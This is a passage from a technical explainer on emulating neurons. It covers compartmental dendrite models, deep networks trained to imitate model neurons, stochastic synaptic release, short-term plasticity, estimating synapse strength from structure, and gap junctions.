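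Mathematicians can solve the cable equation by hand only for simple shapes. For a real cell, modellers use a compartmental model. They start by filling a neuron with dye and tracing its branches under a microscope, recording the position and diameter at many points. Software then divides the tracing into short cylinders, or compartments. Each has to be much shorter than the length constant, so that a single voltage describes it well. The voltage in compartment k follows an equation like the one for a patch of squid axon, with an extra term for the current from each neighbouring compartment j:

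C_k dV_k/dt = synaptic current − channel and leak currents + Σ g_jk (V_j − V_k)

The conductance g_jk is calculated from the diameter, the length and the internal resistivity. For a compartment 50 micrometres long in the branch above, the resistance along the inside is about 24 million ohms, and the resistance across the membrane is about 6.4 billion ohms. Neighbouring compartments therefore stay at similar voltages, and the leak through the membrane matters only over many compartments.

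Tracing shows the cell's shape but not its channels, so the modeller has to choose which channels to include and how many of each to put in each compartment. In 2011, Etay Hay and colleagues published a widely used model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron in the rat cortex. It has 639 dendritic compartments and 12 types of ion channel, some of them unevenly distributed, so simulating it means solving thousands of equations together.

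The traced shape of a dendrite can also be wrong. If a branch is 0.3 micrometres thick and the tracing puts it at 0.4, the model's length constant will be 15 per cent too long and the resistance along the branch 44 per cent too low. Aizenbud, Yoeli and colleagues built models of 24 traced cells in *What makes human cortical pyramidal neurons functionally complex*. To allow for differences in tracing quality, they widened every branch thinner than 0.3 micrometres to that value. They also left out the spines, the small protrusions on which most excitatory synapses sit, and left the effect of spines for further research.

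### Dendrites that produce their own spikes

In a dendrite without voltage-dependent channels, the combined response to nearby inputs is slightly smaller than the sum of the responses to each input alone, because each input brings the voltage closer to the level at which the synaptic current stops. Real dendrites contain voltage-dependent channels, which can make the combined response larger than that sum.

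The most important ones for the models in this section are at the synapses themselves. The neurotransmitter glutamate acts on two main kinds of receptor. AMPA receptors let current through at any voltage and close within a few milliseconds. NMDA receptors stay open for tens of milliseconds, but when the membrane is at rest, magnesium ions block most of them. Aizenbud and colleagues use a standard formula for the fraction that is not blocked:

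B = 1 / (1 + [Mg] e^(−γV) / 3.57)

[Mg] is the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre, V the membrane potential in millivolts, and γ a number that determines how steeply the fraction rises with voltage. With a magnesium concentration of 1 and a γ of 0.08, 1 per cent of the receptors are unblocked at −70 millivolts, 13 per cent at −40 and 42 per cent at −20. The force driving ions through the pores weakens as the voltage rises, but the current at −40 millivolts is still more than five times the current at −70. If enough neighbouring synapses are active together, they raise the voltage, which increases the NMDA current, which raises the voltage further. The resulting NMDA spike stays mostly within one branch and lasts for tens of milliseconds.

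Layer 5 pyramidal neurons can also produce a much larger calcium spike. It starts near the top of the apical dendrite, the long branch that rises from the cell body towards the surface of the cortex. Matthew Larkum, Julius Zhu and Bert Sakmann described in 1999 how a spike from the cell body can help trigger it. When the cell fires, that spike also travels back into the dendrites. If it reaches the upper dendrite within a few milliseconds of an input there, the two can set off a calcium spike even when the input alone would have been too weak. The calcium spike then makes the cell fire a burst. A model without the calcium channels that produce this spike would fire once where the living cell fires several times, and a test that injected current only at the cell body could easily miss the error.

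In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues reported another kind of calcium spike, in dendrites from layers 2 and 3 of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. The review *Dendrites and Efficiency* explains that these spikes are largest when the input just reaches threshold and get smaller as the input gets stronger, whereas an ordinary spike has roughly the same height however strong the input is.

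Such a dendrite could compute the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is active. Either input alone would produce a large spike, and both together would produce a small one. A point neuron that adds its inputs and compares the sum with a threshold cannot do this, because if each input is enough to make it fire, both together are too. Gidon and colleagues demonstrated the computation in a model of the cell, so it is still unknown whether human neurons perform it with their natural inputs.

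Neuroscience News' *Newly identified dendritic action potentials give humans unique brain power* presented the discovery as a source of extra computing power in the human brain. The discovery is a good reason not to model these cells as point neurons, but it doesn't make them especially hard to emulate, since a network of three simple threshold units can also compute exclusive-or. It is harder to find out which channels make the spike shrink and how they behave.

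### Training a network to imitate a model neuron

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) tried to measure how complicated a neuron's input-output function becomes when these dendritic effects act together. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, they trained artificial neural networks to imitate Hay and colleagues' compartmental model of a rat layer 5 cell. These networks consist of layers of simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from the layer before and applies a fixed curve to the sum. The study did not include recordings from a living neuron.

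The researchers stimulated the model cell with random spikes at excitatory and inhibitory synapses all over its dendrites, at rates that made it fire about once a second. For each millisecond, the network had to predict from the recent input spikes whether the model cell would fire and what the voltage at its cell body would be.

They measured the spike predictions by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen millisecond with a spike than to one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The 2020 preprint reported these results:

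| Model cell | Artificial network | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One hidden unit | 0.9971 |
| Layer 5 cell | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9769 |
| Layer 5 cell | Seven layers of 128 units | 0.9911 |
| Layer 5 cell without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units | 0.9913 |

The seven-layer network also explained 94.6 per cent of the variance in the voltage between spikes. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the final version published in *Neuron*, gives a range of five to eight layers for the full cell and confirms that one hidden layer was enough without NMDA receptors. The cell without them still had its branching shape, its 12 types of channel and occasional calcium spikes, so most of the extra layers were needed to model the NMDA receptors.

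With NMDA receptors in place, some of the network's units responded mainly to inputs to the uppermost branches of the apical dendrite. After the receptors were removed, the network learned to ignore nearly all of these inputs, because they no longer helped to predict the cell's spikes. A modeller who left out NMDA receptors could therefore wrongly conclude that a large part of the cell has no influence on its output.

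The group also tested a single branch with nine NMDA synapses, taken from a model of a mouse neuron. A network with one hidden layer of four units was enough to reproduce it. After training on random input, the network predicted how the peak voltage at the cell body depended on the order in which the synapses fired, with a correlation of 0.99. Rall had predicted this effect of order.

Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* reported that about 1,000 artificial neurons had imitated one biological neuron with 99 per cent accuracy. *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, ELSC, puts the number at 600 to 900, and the network's seven layers of 128 units contain 896. The accuracy figure is more misleading. The model cell fired in about one millisecond out of 1,000, so a program that never predicted a spike would be right 99.9 per cent of the time. To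 turn the network's scores into spikes, Beniaguev and colleagues chose a threshold that gave false alarms in 0.2 per cent of the milliseconds without a spike. That is about two false alarms a second, while the cell itself fires about once a second. Some of them would be real spikes that the network placed a millisecond too early or too late, which matters little for most purposes, but a network with an AUC of 0.99 is still far from a perfect copy.

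The network was several orders of magnitude faster than the compartmental model. A forum post about *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* quotes a figure of about 2,000 times faster from an earlier draft. Getting this speedup first requires building the compartmental model, using it to generate the training data, and training the network for several days.

### Comparing human and rat neurons

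Aizenbud and colleagues, including Beniaguev, Segev and London, later used the same method to compare cells. *PNAS* published the work in 2026. Instead of looking for the smallest network that fits a cell, they kept the network at three layers of 128 units and measured how well it could imitate each of 12 human and 12 rat pyramidal neurons, again in the form of compartmental models. For each cell they ran 12,000 simulations of ten seconds. They then converted the AUC into a Functional Complexity Index (FCI), with a formula that also appears in their data release, *FCI neuron TCNs*:

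FCI = log₁₀[1000 × (1 − AUC)] / log₁₀[1000 × (1 − 0.9)]

The denominator equals 2. An AUC of 0.99 makes the numerator log₁₀(10), or 1, so the index is 0.5. An AUC of 0.999 gives an index of 0, and an AUC of 0.9 gives 1. A higher index means the network did worse.

The average index was 0.38 for the human cells and 0.22 for the rat cells, corresponding to AUCs of about 0.994 and 0.997. The network therefore predicted both kinds of cell well, but it fell short of a perfect score by about twice as much for the human cells. The lowest human value was 0.3146 and the highest rat value was 0.2510. Each of these is the best of three training runs, and individual runs varied quite a lot. One rat cell scored from 0.2510 to 0.3148, which slightly overlaps the human range. The difference between the averages is still much larger than this variation.

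Both shape and synapses contributed to it. The total area of the dendrites alone accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in the index, while the number of branches between two forks accounted for only 29 per cent. When Aizenbud and colleagues gave every cell rat synapses, the human cells still scored higher on average, but by less. Human synapses had larger conductances and a steeper NMDA response, but neither property alone raised the index much. In a model of a human layer 2/3 cell with both properties, the voltage at the cell body began to climb steeply once about 35 synapses on one branch were active together. With rat synapses, the response was still roughly linear at that number.

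The human synapse values are uncertain, however. They come from *Human Cortical Pyramidal Neurons* (2018), which modelled six human cells and used those models to predict the conductances. Aizenbud and colleagues also mention a later study that disagrees about how human NMDA receptors differ from those of rodents. Aizenbud's models have voltage-dependent sodium and potassium channels only in the cell body and axon, so they cannot produce the calcium spikes that Larkum and Gidon described. The team explains that few models with such channels in the dendrites have been validated against experiments. Adding these channels could change the comparison in either direction.

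The index measures only how badly one particular network imitates a cell that receives random input. The ranking of the cells stayed almost the same when Aizenbud and colleagues used networks with two or seven layers, but all of these networks were of one type. The university's press release on AlphaGalileo, *The Secret of Human Intelligence May Lie in the Power*, goes further and treats a cell that is harder to imitate as a more powerful computer.

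### Smaller models of the same function

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, suspected that Beniaguev and colleagues needed such large networks partly because they had chosen a type with no memory. At every millisecond, the network had to recompute the cell's state from a window of past inputs, whereas a neuron retains information about its recent past in its voltages and ion concentrations.

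The model that Spieler and colleagues designed, the ELM neuron, has a set of memory units that leak in a similar way. Each unit m changes at every time step according to:

m(t) = κ m(t − 1) + c (1 − κ) u(t),  κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

Δt is the length of the step, τ the unit's time constant, and c a fixed scale. If τ is 25 milliseconds and the step is one millisecond, κ is 0.96, so the unit keeps 96 per cent of its value from one step to the next. A small network with one hidden layer computes the update u(t) from the synaptic inputs and the current values of all the memory units.

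On the data from Beniaguev and colleagues, the ELM neuron matched the original network's AUC of 0.991 with about 53,000 adjustable parameters instead of about 10 million. A second version, which first adds up the inputs from neighbouring synapses, roughly as a dendritic branch does, needed only 8,000. Spieler and colleagues also tested which parts of the model were necessary. It needed 10 to 20 memory units, far more than the one or two variables in a typical integrate-and-fire model, and its predictions became much worse without the hidden layer. It still worked well enough when all the memory units had the same time constant of about 25 milliseconds.

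A still simpler description dates from 2003. Panayiota Poirazi, Terrence Brannon and Bartlett Mel studied a compartmental model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and found that they could predict its firing rate with a two-layer formula:

firing rate = g[Σ α_i s(n_i)]

Here n_i is the number of active synapses on branch i, s is an S-shaped curve, α_i is the weight of that branch, and g converts the total into a firing rate. The formula agrees with experiments summarised in *Multiclass Classification by Adaptive Network of Dendritic Neurons with Binary Synapses*. In those experiments, inputs to the same branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs to different branches added up.

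Suppose that s(n) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(n−20)/3)), so that a branch reaches half its maximum response with 20 active synapses. Thirty active synapses on one branch then contribute 0.97, but ten on each of three branches contribute only 0.10 in total. With more input, spreading the synapses out can give the larger response, since 60 on one branch contribute 1.0 and 30 on each of two branches contribute 1.9 in total. A point neuron whose response depends only on the number of active synapses would respond the same way whether they were on one branch or several.

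Two layers were enough for Poirazi and colleagues partly because they predicted an average firing rate, whereas Beniaguev and colleagues predicted spikes to the millisecond. Kim, Ujfalussy and Lengyel (2023) show in *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* what a simple model can miss when timing matters. They fitted several models to a compartmental model of a hippocampal neuron with 2,000 excitatory and 200 inhibitory inputs. The activity of these inputs resembled what the cell would receive while an animal ran around a track. A two-layer model explained 96 per cent of the variance in the voltage at the cell body.

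The remaining errors were mostly near the firing threshold. The simulated dendrites produced brief sodium spikes, which appeared at the cell body as small bumps in the voltage. These bumps contributed little to the variance but strongly affected when the cell fired. The two-layer model could not reproduce them because its units had no internal dynamics and so could not respond briefly to a sustained input. Kim and colleagues did better by modelling the sodium spikes separately from everything else and adding the two models' outputs. They also found that AUC could not distinguish spike predictions that took the dendritic sodium spikes into account from predictions that ignored them, because the score depends mostly on the many milliseconds in which nothing happens. The scores of Beniaguev and Spieler have the same weakness, so a model with an AUC of 0.991 may still get the details of spike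 timing wrong.

### Does a deep network mean a neuron is too complex to emulate?

In the experiments of Beniaguev and Aizenbud, the networks imitated a computer model of a neuron, so the results cannot show that a neuron is too complicated to copy. The model could be simulated despite its complexity, and the trained network then reproduced most of its behaviour much faster. The experiments are evidence against using a simple point neuron to stand in for a cell of this type.

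The number of layers is also a poor measure of complexity. Beniaguev and colleagues describe their result as an upper bound, since a better search might find a smaller network, and Spieler and colleagues did find one with about a thousandth of the parameters. In the discussion of *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron* (St Jules, 2021), Geoffrey Irving noted that nobody had measured how many biological neurons it would take to imitate one artificial neuron or a small artificial network. Two kinds of device can each be bad at imitating the other because they work differently, so needing many artificial neurons to imitate a biological one does not show that the biological neuron is more powerful. Irving also saw no reason to think that imitating many biological neurons together would still take 1,000 artificial neurons for each.

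The smaller networks would probably also need less computation. If each parameter takes part in one multiplication per millisecond, a network with 10 million parameters needs about 10¹⁰ multiplications per second, and one with 8,000 needs about 10⁷. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates come to 10¹¹ operations per second for a neuron with compartments and 10⁷ for a simple spiking unit. By this rough calculation, a model that includes much of what dendrites do could need about as much computation as they estimated for a model without dendrites.

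Another commenter in the same discussion, steve2152, argued that much of a neuron's complexity probably does nothing useful. An accurate model of a single transistor needs three equations and 22 parameters, but in a digital chip the transistor only has to be on or off. ELSC likewise leaves open which of the neuron's abilities the brain actually uses. This is a good argument if the goal is a machine that thinks as well as a brain does. It helps less with emulating a particular brain, because the builder would first have to know which details can be left out without affecting the rest of the brain. steve2152 made a similar exception for microscopic worms, which have so few neurons that they may depend on every detail of each cell's response.

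All of these networks are simulations in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, so they would normally need retraining to predict the effect of a channel-blocking drug, though this may be changing. One network with built-in memory, trained on a model neuron, could also reproduce the sodium and potassium currents, and could handle changes in conductance without further training (*Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*).

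The most serious limitation is that every one of these networks was fitted to another model rather than to a real neuron. The neuroscientist Grace Lindsay made this point to Quanta Magazine, which added that real neurons may be more complex still, since nobody can yet record the full input-output function of a living one. That would require recording or controlling thousands of synapses while also recording the cell's voltage. The networks therefore show that a good compartmental model can be compressed, but they don't test whether that model is accurate.

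Experiments on living dendrites can test smaller parts of the claim. In two-photon glutamate uncaging, a laser releases glutamate at chosen points on a dendrite, so the experimenter knows which synapses are active and when. *Dendritic nonlinearities are tuned for efficient spike-based computations in cortical circuits* used a theory of how dendrites ought to combine their usual inputs. The theory accurately predicted how two types of pyramidal neuron responded to patterns of glutamate release. This suggests that fairly simple rules can describe how some dendrites combine inputs, though predicting the response to a few stimulated points is much easier than predicting the response to the thousands of synapses active in a working brain.

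## Modelling the synapse

The dendrite models in the last section mostly assumed that a spike arriving at a synapse opens a conductance of known size. In living synapses, the same spike can produce a large response, a small one or none, and the average response depends on how recently the synapse was last active. A model neuron therefore needs to describe how the synapse releases transmitter as well as the receptors that respond to it.

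### From spike to current

The end of an axon holds neurotransmitter in vesicles, small spheres of membrane about 40 nanometres across. SNARE proteins attach some of them to the active zone, the patch of membrane that faces the next cell. A spike opens calcium channels in the active zone. Calcium flows in and binds to synaptotagmin 1, a protein on the vesicle, and the vesicle fuses with the membrane and empties into the gap between the cells. *Probabilities of evoked and spontaneous synaptic transmission at individual active zones*, a study of fruit fly synapses, outlines these molecular steps. The steps take a few tenths of a millisecond at a mammal's body temperature.

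Biologists have identified the main proteins at each step. But for a particular synapse, they usually don't know how many vesicles are ready to fuse or how close each one is to a calcium channel, and both affect the chance of release. That chance varies even among the active zones that one neuron forms with the same partner, according to *Ca2+ channel and active zone protein abundance intersects with input-specific synapse organization*.

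The transmitter stays in the gap only briefly. In *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*, Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022) simulated a vesicle releasing 3,000 molecules of glutamate, which filled the gap within 10 microseconds. Glutamate diffuses out again in less than 100 microseconds, and nearby glial cells then take it up. The current lasts for milliseconds because the receptors stay open after the glutamate has gone. A modeller can therefore usually leave out the diffusing molecules and start a current of standard shape at the moment of release.

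*Multivesicular release favors short term synaptic depression in hippocampal autapses* distinguishes asynchronous release, in which vesicles fuse after a delay following a spike, from spontaneous release, in which they fuse without a spike.

### Release in packets

Spontaneous release provided the first evidence that transmitter comes in packets. In the early 1950s Paul Fatt and Bernard Katz recorded tiny voltage changes, roughly equal in size, in frog muscle whose nerve was silent. In *Quantal components of the end-plate potential* (1954), del Castillo and Katz examined how these events related to the muscle's normal response. They lowered the calcium around the nerve until each spike released very little transmitter. Some spikes then had no effect, and the others produced responses about one, two or three times the size of a spontaneous event.

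The packet theory also predicts how often a spike will release no packets. If a nerve ending has many release sites, each with a small chance of releasing a packet, the number released per spike follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of releasing none is then e^(−m), where m is the average number per spike. Boyd and Martin tested this in cat muscle in 1956. The average response was 0.933 millivolts and the average spontaneous event was 0.4 millivolts, so m was 2.33. At that value, about 19 of the 198 spikes they triggered should have produced no response, and they observed 18 such failures.

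Synapses in the brain have far fewer release sites than those on muscle, so modellers generally use a binomial distribution instead. Suppose a synapse has N independent sites, each of which releases a packet with probability p, and each packet raises the voltage by q. The chance that exactly k packets are released is:

P(k) = [N! / (k! (N − k)!)] × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k)

The response has an average of Npq and a variance of q²Np(1 − p), to which *Identifiability of a Binomial Synapse* (Gontier and Pfister, 2020) adds the variance of the recording noise. With five sites (N), a release probability (p) of 0.5 and 0.2 millivolts per packet (q), the average is 0.5 millivolts. The variance is 0.04 × 5 × 0.25 = 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.22 millivolts. All five sites fail together about 3 per cent of the time (0.5⁵).

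Dürst and colleagues fitted this model to individual synapses in slices of rat hippocampus, using a protein that lights up when it binds glutamate. The 27 synapses had between one and eight releasable vesicles, with a median of three. The median release probability per vesicle was 0.08 when the surrounding fluid contained 1 millimole of calcium per litre, and 0.79 when it contained 4. A synapse with these median values would fail 78 per cent of the time at the lower concentration and 1 per cent at the higher. They regard the lower concentration as close to that in an awake animal, so a model based on recordings in calcium-rich fluid may release far too much transmitter. They found that two neighbouring synapses on one axon failed independently, which suggests that the randomness arises at each synapse rather than as the spike travels along the axon.

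Estimating N, p and q from recordings is harder than using them in a model, because different combinations can produce similar responses. Ten sites with a probability of one third and 0.15 millivolts per packet give the same mean and variance as the five sites in the example. The failure rate is 1.7 per cent instead of 3.1, but an experimenter would need more than a thousand trials to detect the difference reliably. Gontier and Pfister distinguish parameters that perfect data would determine from those that a real experiment can determine. The binomial model's parameters can meet the first condition without meeting the second. Dürst and colleagues found that different combinations of N and p fitted almost equally well, so they chose the smallest N that came within 2 per cent of the best fit.

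The binomial model is also a simplification. Release probabilities differ between sites, and the timing of release suggests that sites are not entirely independent.

### The receptors

Once a packet has been released, its effect depends on the receptors. A common model of the current is:

I = g × s(t) × (V − E)

Here g is the maximum conductance, V the membrane potential, and E the voltage at which the current reverses direction. The function s(t) rises quickly after release and then decays, often as e^(−t/τ). For NMDA receptors, modellers multiply the conductance by the fraction of channels that magnesium does not block, using the formula from the last section. GABA, the main inhibitory transmitter in the brain, acts on two types of receptor. The values below are typical but vary with temperature and the receptor's protein subunits.

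| Receptor | Transmitter | Main ions | Reversal voltage | Decay time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMPA | Glutamate | Sodium, potassium | 0 mV | 2–5 ms |
| NMDA | Glutamate | Sodium, potassium, calcium | 0 mV | 50–150 ms |
| GABA-A | GABA | Chloride | About −70 mV | 5–20 ms |
| GABA-B | GABA | Potassium | About −90 mV | 100–300 ms |

GABA-A receptors can inhibit a cell without changing its voltage. In a neuron that rests at −70 millivolts with a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens, a steady excitatory conductance of 1 nanosiemens raises the voltage by 6.4 millivolts. Adding 10 nanosiemens of GABA-A conductance alone doesn't change the voltage, because the neuron is already at that current's reversal voltage. But with both conductances active, the rise is only 3.3 millivolts. A model that represents inhibition as a fixed negative current would miss this.

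### Responses that change from spike to spike

When spikes arrive in quick succession, a synapse may run short of vesicles, and its responses shrink (short-term depression). Calcium left over from earlier spikes can also raise the release probability, which makes the responses grow (short-term facilitation). Both effects fade within seconds, unlike the lasting changes involved in learning.

The most widely used model of these effects comes from Misha Tsodyks and Henry Markram. It has two variables: R, the fraction of the synapse's transmitter that is available, and u, the fraction of the available transmitter that a spike releases. In one common version, they change between spikes according to:

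dR/dt = (1 − R) / τ_D,  du/dt = −u / τ_F

When a spike arrives, u first increases by U(1 − u), where U is a constant between 0 and 1. The synapse then releases an amount uR, which is subtracted from R. The response to the spike is proportional to uR. R recovers with time constant τ_D, and u decays with time constant τ_F.

*The neuronal response at extended timescales* takes values for a depressing synapse from Tsodyks and Markram's 1997 paper: U is 0.67 and τ_D is 800 milliseconds. If u returns to zero between spikes, so that there is no facilitation, and spikes arrive every 50 milliseconds, the first spike uses 67 per cent of the transmitter, and R recovers only from 0.33 to 0.37 before the next one. The second response is 37 per cent of the first, the third 18 per cent, and the fourth 11 per cent. If instead U is 0.1, τ_D is 100 milliseconds and τ_F is 500 milliseconds, the second response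 is 170 per cent of the first, and the third 213 per cent. The first synapse mainly signals that its input has just begun to fire, while the second responds best to sustained firing.

Published parameters need to be read with care because versions of the model differ. *Postsynaptic frequency filters shaped by the interplay of synaptic short-term plasticity and cellular time scales* calculates release from the value of u just after a spike has increased it, while *Linear-nonlinear cascades capture synaptic dynamics* uses the value just before the increase. If U and the resting value of u are both 0.5, a first spike releases 75 per cent of the transmitter under the first convention and 50 per cent under the second. Values described as typical also vary. *Unified pre- and postsynaptic long-term plasticity enables reliable and flexible learning* uses a recovery time of 200 milliseconds for synapses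 between pyramidal neurons, a quarter of the 1997 figure.

These equations describe average responses. Gontier and Pfister's full model restores the randomness by letting each available vesicle fuse with probability u and each empty site refill with probability 1 − e^(−Δt/τ_D), where Δt is the time between spikes. The choice of N and p also affects how a modelled synapse responds to repeated spikes. The five-site and ten-site synapses above have the same average response to a single spike, but if a second spike follows before any vesicle is replaced or any facilitation occurs, the average falls to 0.25 millivolts at the five-site synapse and 0.33 millivolts at the ten-site synapse. *Selective, genetically induced increase in synaptic vesicle priming* notes that changing the number of sites or the packet size scales every response in a train equally, whereas changing the release probability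 alters the pattern. According to the same study, release probability varies a hundredfold between synapses.

A single neuron can need more than one set of synapse parameters. Holderith and Nusser (2026), in *Incomplete synaptic vesicle priming functionally disconnects CA1 pyramidal cells*, imaged glutamate release at 1,263 boutons, the swellings on an axon that form synapses, in slices of mouse hippocampus. Boutons that contacted one type of inhibitory neuron released glutamate readily at first and then released less (depression), while those that contacted another type released little at first and then more (facilitation). Both kinds of bouton can occur on the same axon, so a modeller has to know which type of cell each bouton contacts.

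### How much structure reveals

A brain contains far too many synapses to record from each one. If their strengths were visible in electron microscope images, a connectome would supply many of the missing values.

The best evidence that a synapse's strength can be estimated from its size comes from *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler et al., 2021). Holler and colleagues recorded from connected pairs of pyramidal neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then examined every likely contact between them under an electron microscope. Strength increased in direct proportion to synapse size. They also estimated that each synapse had at least 2.7 release sites on average, which is a reason to model a synapse as able to release more than one packet of neurotransmitter at a time.

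Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, investigated how precisely synapse size is controlled. They looked for pairs of spines on the same dendrite that received input from the same axon, because both spines had been exposed to the same spikes. In 17 such pairs from rat hippocampus, the two spine heads had nearly identical volumes, with a median coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) of 8.3 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for spines that shared an axon but were on different dendrites.

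Spine volumes in the sample covered a 60-fold range. Bartol and colleagues calculated that about 26 sizes would fit into this range if neighbouring sizes had to be distinguishable 69 per cent of the time. Each size would then be about 17 per cent larger than the one before, and 26 sizes correspond to 4.7 bits of information. Requiring 76 per cent accuracy reduces the number of sizes to 23, and the estimate is based on few pairs. The number of sizes can be treated as the number of synaptic strengths only if size reliably predicts strength.

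That assumption does not hold everywhere. *Structure–function relation of the developing calyx of Held synapse in vivo* reports that the strength of a giant synapse in the developing auditory brainstem rose roughly with the cube root of the area containing transmitter-filled vesicles, so doubling the area would increase the strength by only about 27 per cent. In layer 5 of the rat cortex, Markram and colleagues found that response sizes varied 20-fold across pairs of neurons. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers of cat visual cortex* notes that the number and position of the synapses explained little of this variation, and that simulations by Markram and colleagues pointed to differences in release probability.

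Holderith and Nusser found that silent boutons, which release no detectable glutamate, can look normal under an electron microscope. They measured release first, then imaged 65 of the boutons, 17 of which contacted spines on other pyramidal cells. Only 12 per cent of those 17 released detectable glutamate after one spike, and about a quarter released none after nine. Spine volume was only weakly related to the amount released. Raising the calcium concentration and adding a drug that helps prepare vesicles for fusion made silent boutons release glutamate, so they had the machinery for release but it was not ready.

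Seventeen connections is a small sample, and a bouton that is silent in one test may not always be silent. If each spike had a 10 per cent chance of causing release, nine spikes in a row would all fail to cause it 39 per cent of the time. But a model that gave all 17 connections a strength based on their size would greatly overestimate how strongly these cells excite one another. Holler's proportional relationship may work well for the cortical connections she and her colleagues measured, but modellers would have to test it again for each type of connection.

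Electron microscopy also reveals little about which receptors a synapse has. Some synapses in the hippocampus have NMDA receptors but no AMPA receptors, so glutamate triggers almost no current when the cell is at rest. Zanichelli and colleagues see expansion microscopy as a partial remedy. It enlarges the tissue so that a light microscope can resolve synapses, and it can preserve labels for particular proteins.

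Finer protein maps might reveal the number of release sites. *Nano-organization of synapses defines synaptic release properties at cortical neuron dendritic spines* (Jafri, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) compared spines with one and two clusters of PSD-95, a protein that helps hold receptors in place. The smallest spontaneous events were the same size in both, but spines with two clusters had more events that seemed to involve three packets. The increase was 2.2-fold with a calcium sensor and 25-fold with a glutamate sensor, so its size is very uncertain. On the other side of the synapse, clusters of the protein Munc13-1 can mark release sites, but *Altered Molecular Composition of a Specific Subset of Prefrontal Cortical Excitatory Synapses in Schizophrenia* treats such markers as indirect estimates, because only functional recordings measure release directly.

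### Electrical synapses

Some neurons also communicate without a transmitter. At a gap junction, a cluster of channels connects the insides of two cells, and current flows directly between them. Most nervous systems use both these electrical synapses and chemical ones (Cárdenas-García, Ijaz and colleagues, 2024, *The components of an electrical synapse as revealed by expansion microscopy*).

Gap junctions are easy to model because the current through them is usually close to g(V₁ − V₂), the same expression that connects two compartments of one neuron. If the junction has a conductance of 1 nanosiemens and the receiving cell has a leak conductance of 10 nanosiemens, a steady change of 10 millivolts in one cell shifts the other by about 0.9 millivolts. A spike shifts the second cell by a smaller fraction of its height because it is too brief to charge that cell's membrane fully.

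Finding gap junctions is much harder. The two membranes at a gap junction are only a few nanometres apart, while the tissue slices used for connectomes are often tens of nanometres thick. *Comparative connectomics reveals stage-specific gap junction rewiring that reshapes avoidance behavior*, a study of the worm, also attributes the difficulty to uneven staining and membranes that lie at an angle to the slice. The study maps the worm's gap junctions but advises caution about the full network. The map of a male fly's nerve cord used in *The Drosophila connectome reveals axo-axonic synapses on descending neurons* contains no gap junctions, so a simulation built from it omits any effect they have.

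Labelling the channel proteins is a possible solution. *Rapid reconstruction of neural circuits using tissue expansion and light sheet microscopy* demonstrated this in flies with an antibody against one of their eight types of gap-junction protein. *Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* did the same in mammals, but for a protein that connects astrocytes (a type of glial cell) rather than neurons.

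### What random release means for precision

As with other noise in a neuron, an emulation has to match the probabilities of release, not each random event. A single response from the five-site synapse varies by 45 per cent of its average, so knowing that average to within 10 per cent may seem pointless.

This is wrong when many synapses act together, because independent noise partly cancels across synapses, as it does across cells, but a shared error does not. Suppose 40 such synapses are active together and their responses add up. The total averages 20 millivolts, with a standard deviation of 1.4 millivolts. Independent errors of about 10 per cent in the modelled strengths would typically shift the total by only 0.3 millivolts. But if every strength is 10 per cent too high, the total is 2 millivolts too high on average, which is more than the standard deviation. An error in the assumed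 calcium concentration could easily affect all the synapses in this way.

Random release is also compatible with precisely controlled strength. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many spikes a synapse would have to average over to reach the 8.3 per cent precision they saw in spine size. If release is the only source of randomness, the synapse would need 145 spikes at a release probability of 0.5 and 1,306 at a probability of 0.1. At one spike per second, 1,306 spikes would take about 22 minutes, so a synapse that lasts for hours or days has time to average over them.

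A modeller also can't always replace random release with its average. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises by 15 millivolts, and 28 of the five-site synapses are active together. Their average total is 14 millivolts, so a model that used only averages would never fire. With random release, the total reaches 15 millivolts about one time in five. A modeller can reproduce this by drawing random numbers for each vesicle, but must first know how many vesicles there are and how likely each is to fuse.

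## Neuromodulators, glia and other signals outside the synapse

A synapse's release probability can change within a minute if the chemicals around it change. Norepinephrine, which the brain releases during arousal, can lower this probability, and other chemicals alter the ion channels in the dendrites and cell body. A model neuron with fixed parameters therefore reproduces the cell in only one state. A modeller who wants to cover other states has to know which signals reach the cell from outside its synapses and how they affect it.

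### How a neuromodulator acts

Most neuromodulators bind to G-protein-coupled receptors, which, unlike AMPA and GABA-A receptors, are not channels. Binding activates a G protein on the inner side of the membrane. Some G proteins open or close nearby channels directly, but many switch on an enzyme that makes a second messenger, a small molecule that spreads through the cell and sets off further reactions. The effect usually lasts seconds to minutes.

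For example, when norepinephrine binds to beta receptors on a pyramidal neuron in the hippocampus, the cell makes more of the second messenger cyclic AMP. Cyclic AMP activates an enzyme that reduces one of the potassium currents responsible for adaptation, so a neuron that would have stopped after a few spikes keeps firing. The effect depends on the receptor as well as the chemical. According to the review *Glial-Dopamine crosstalk*, two of the five dopamine receptors raise cyclic AMP and the other three lower it, so dopamine can affect neighbouring cells in opposite ways.

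A modeller can represent this with one slow variable, s, that scales a conductance:

g(t) = g₀ [1 − a s(t)],  τ ds/dt = −s + c / (c + K)

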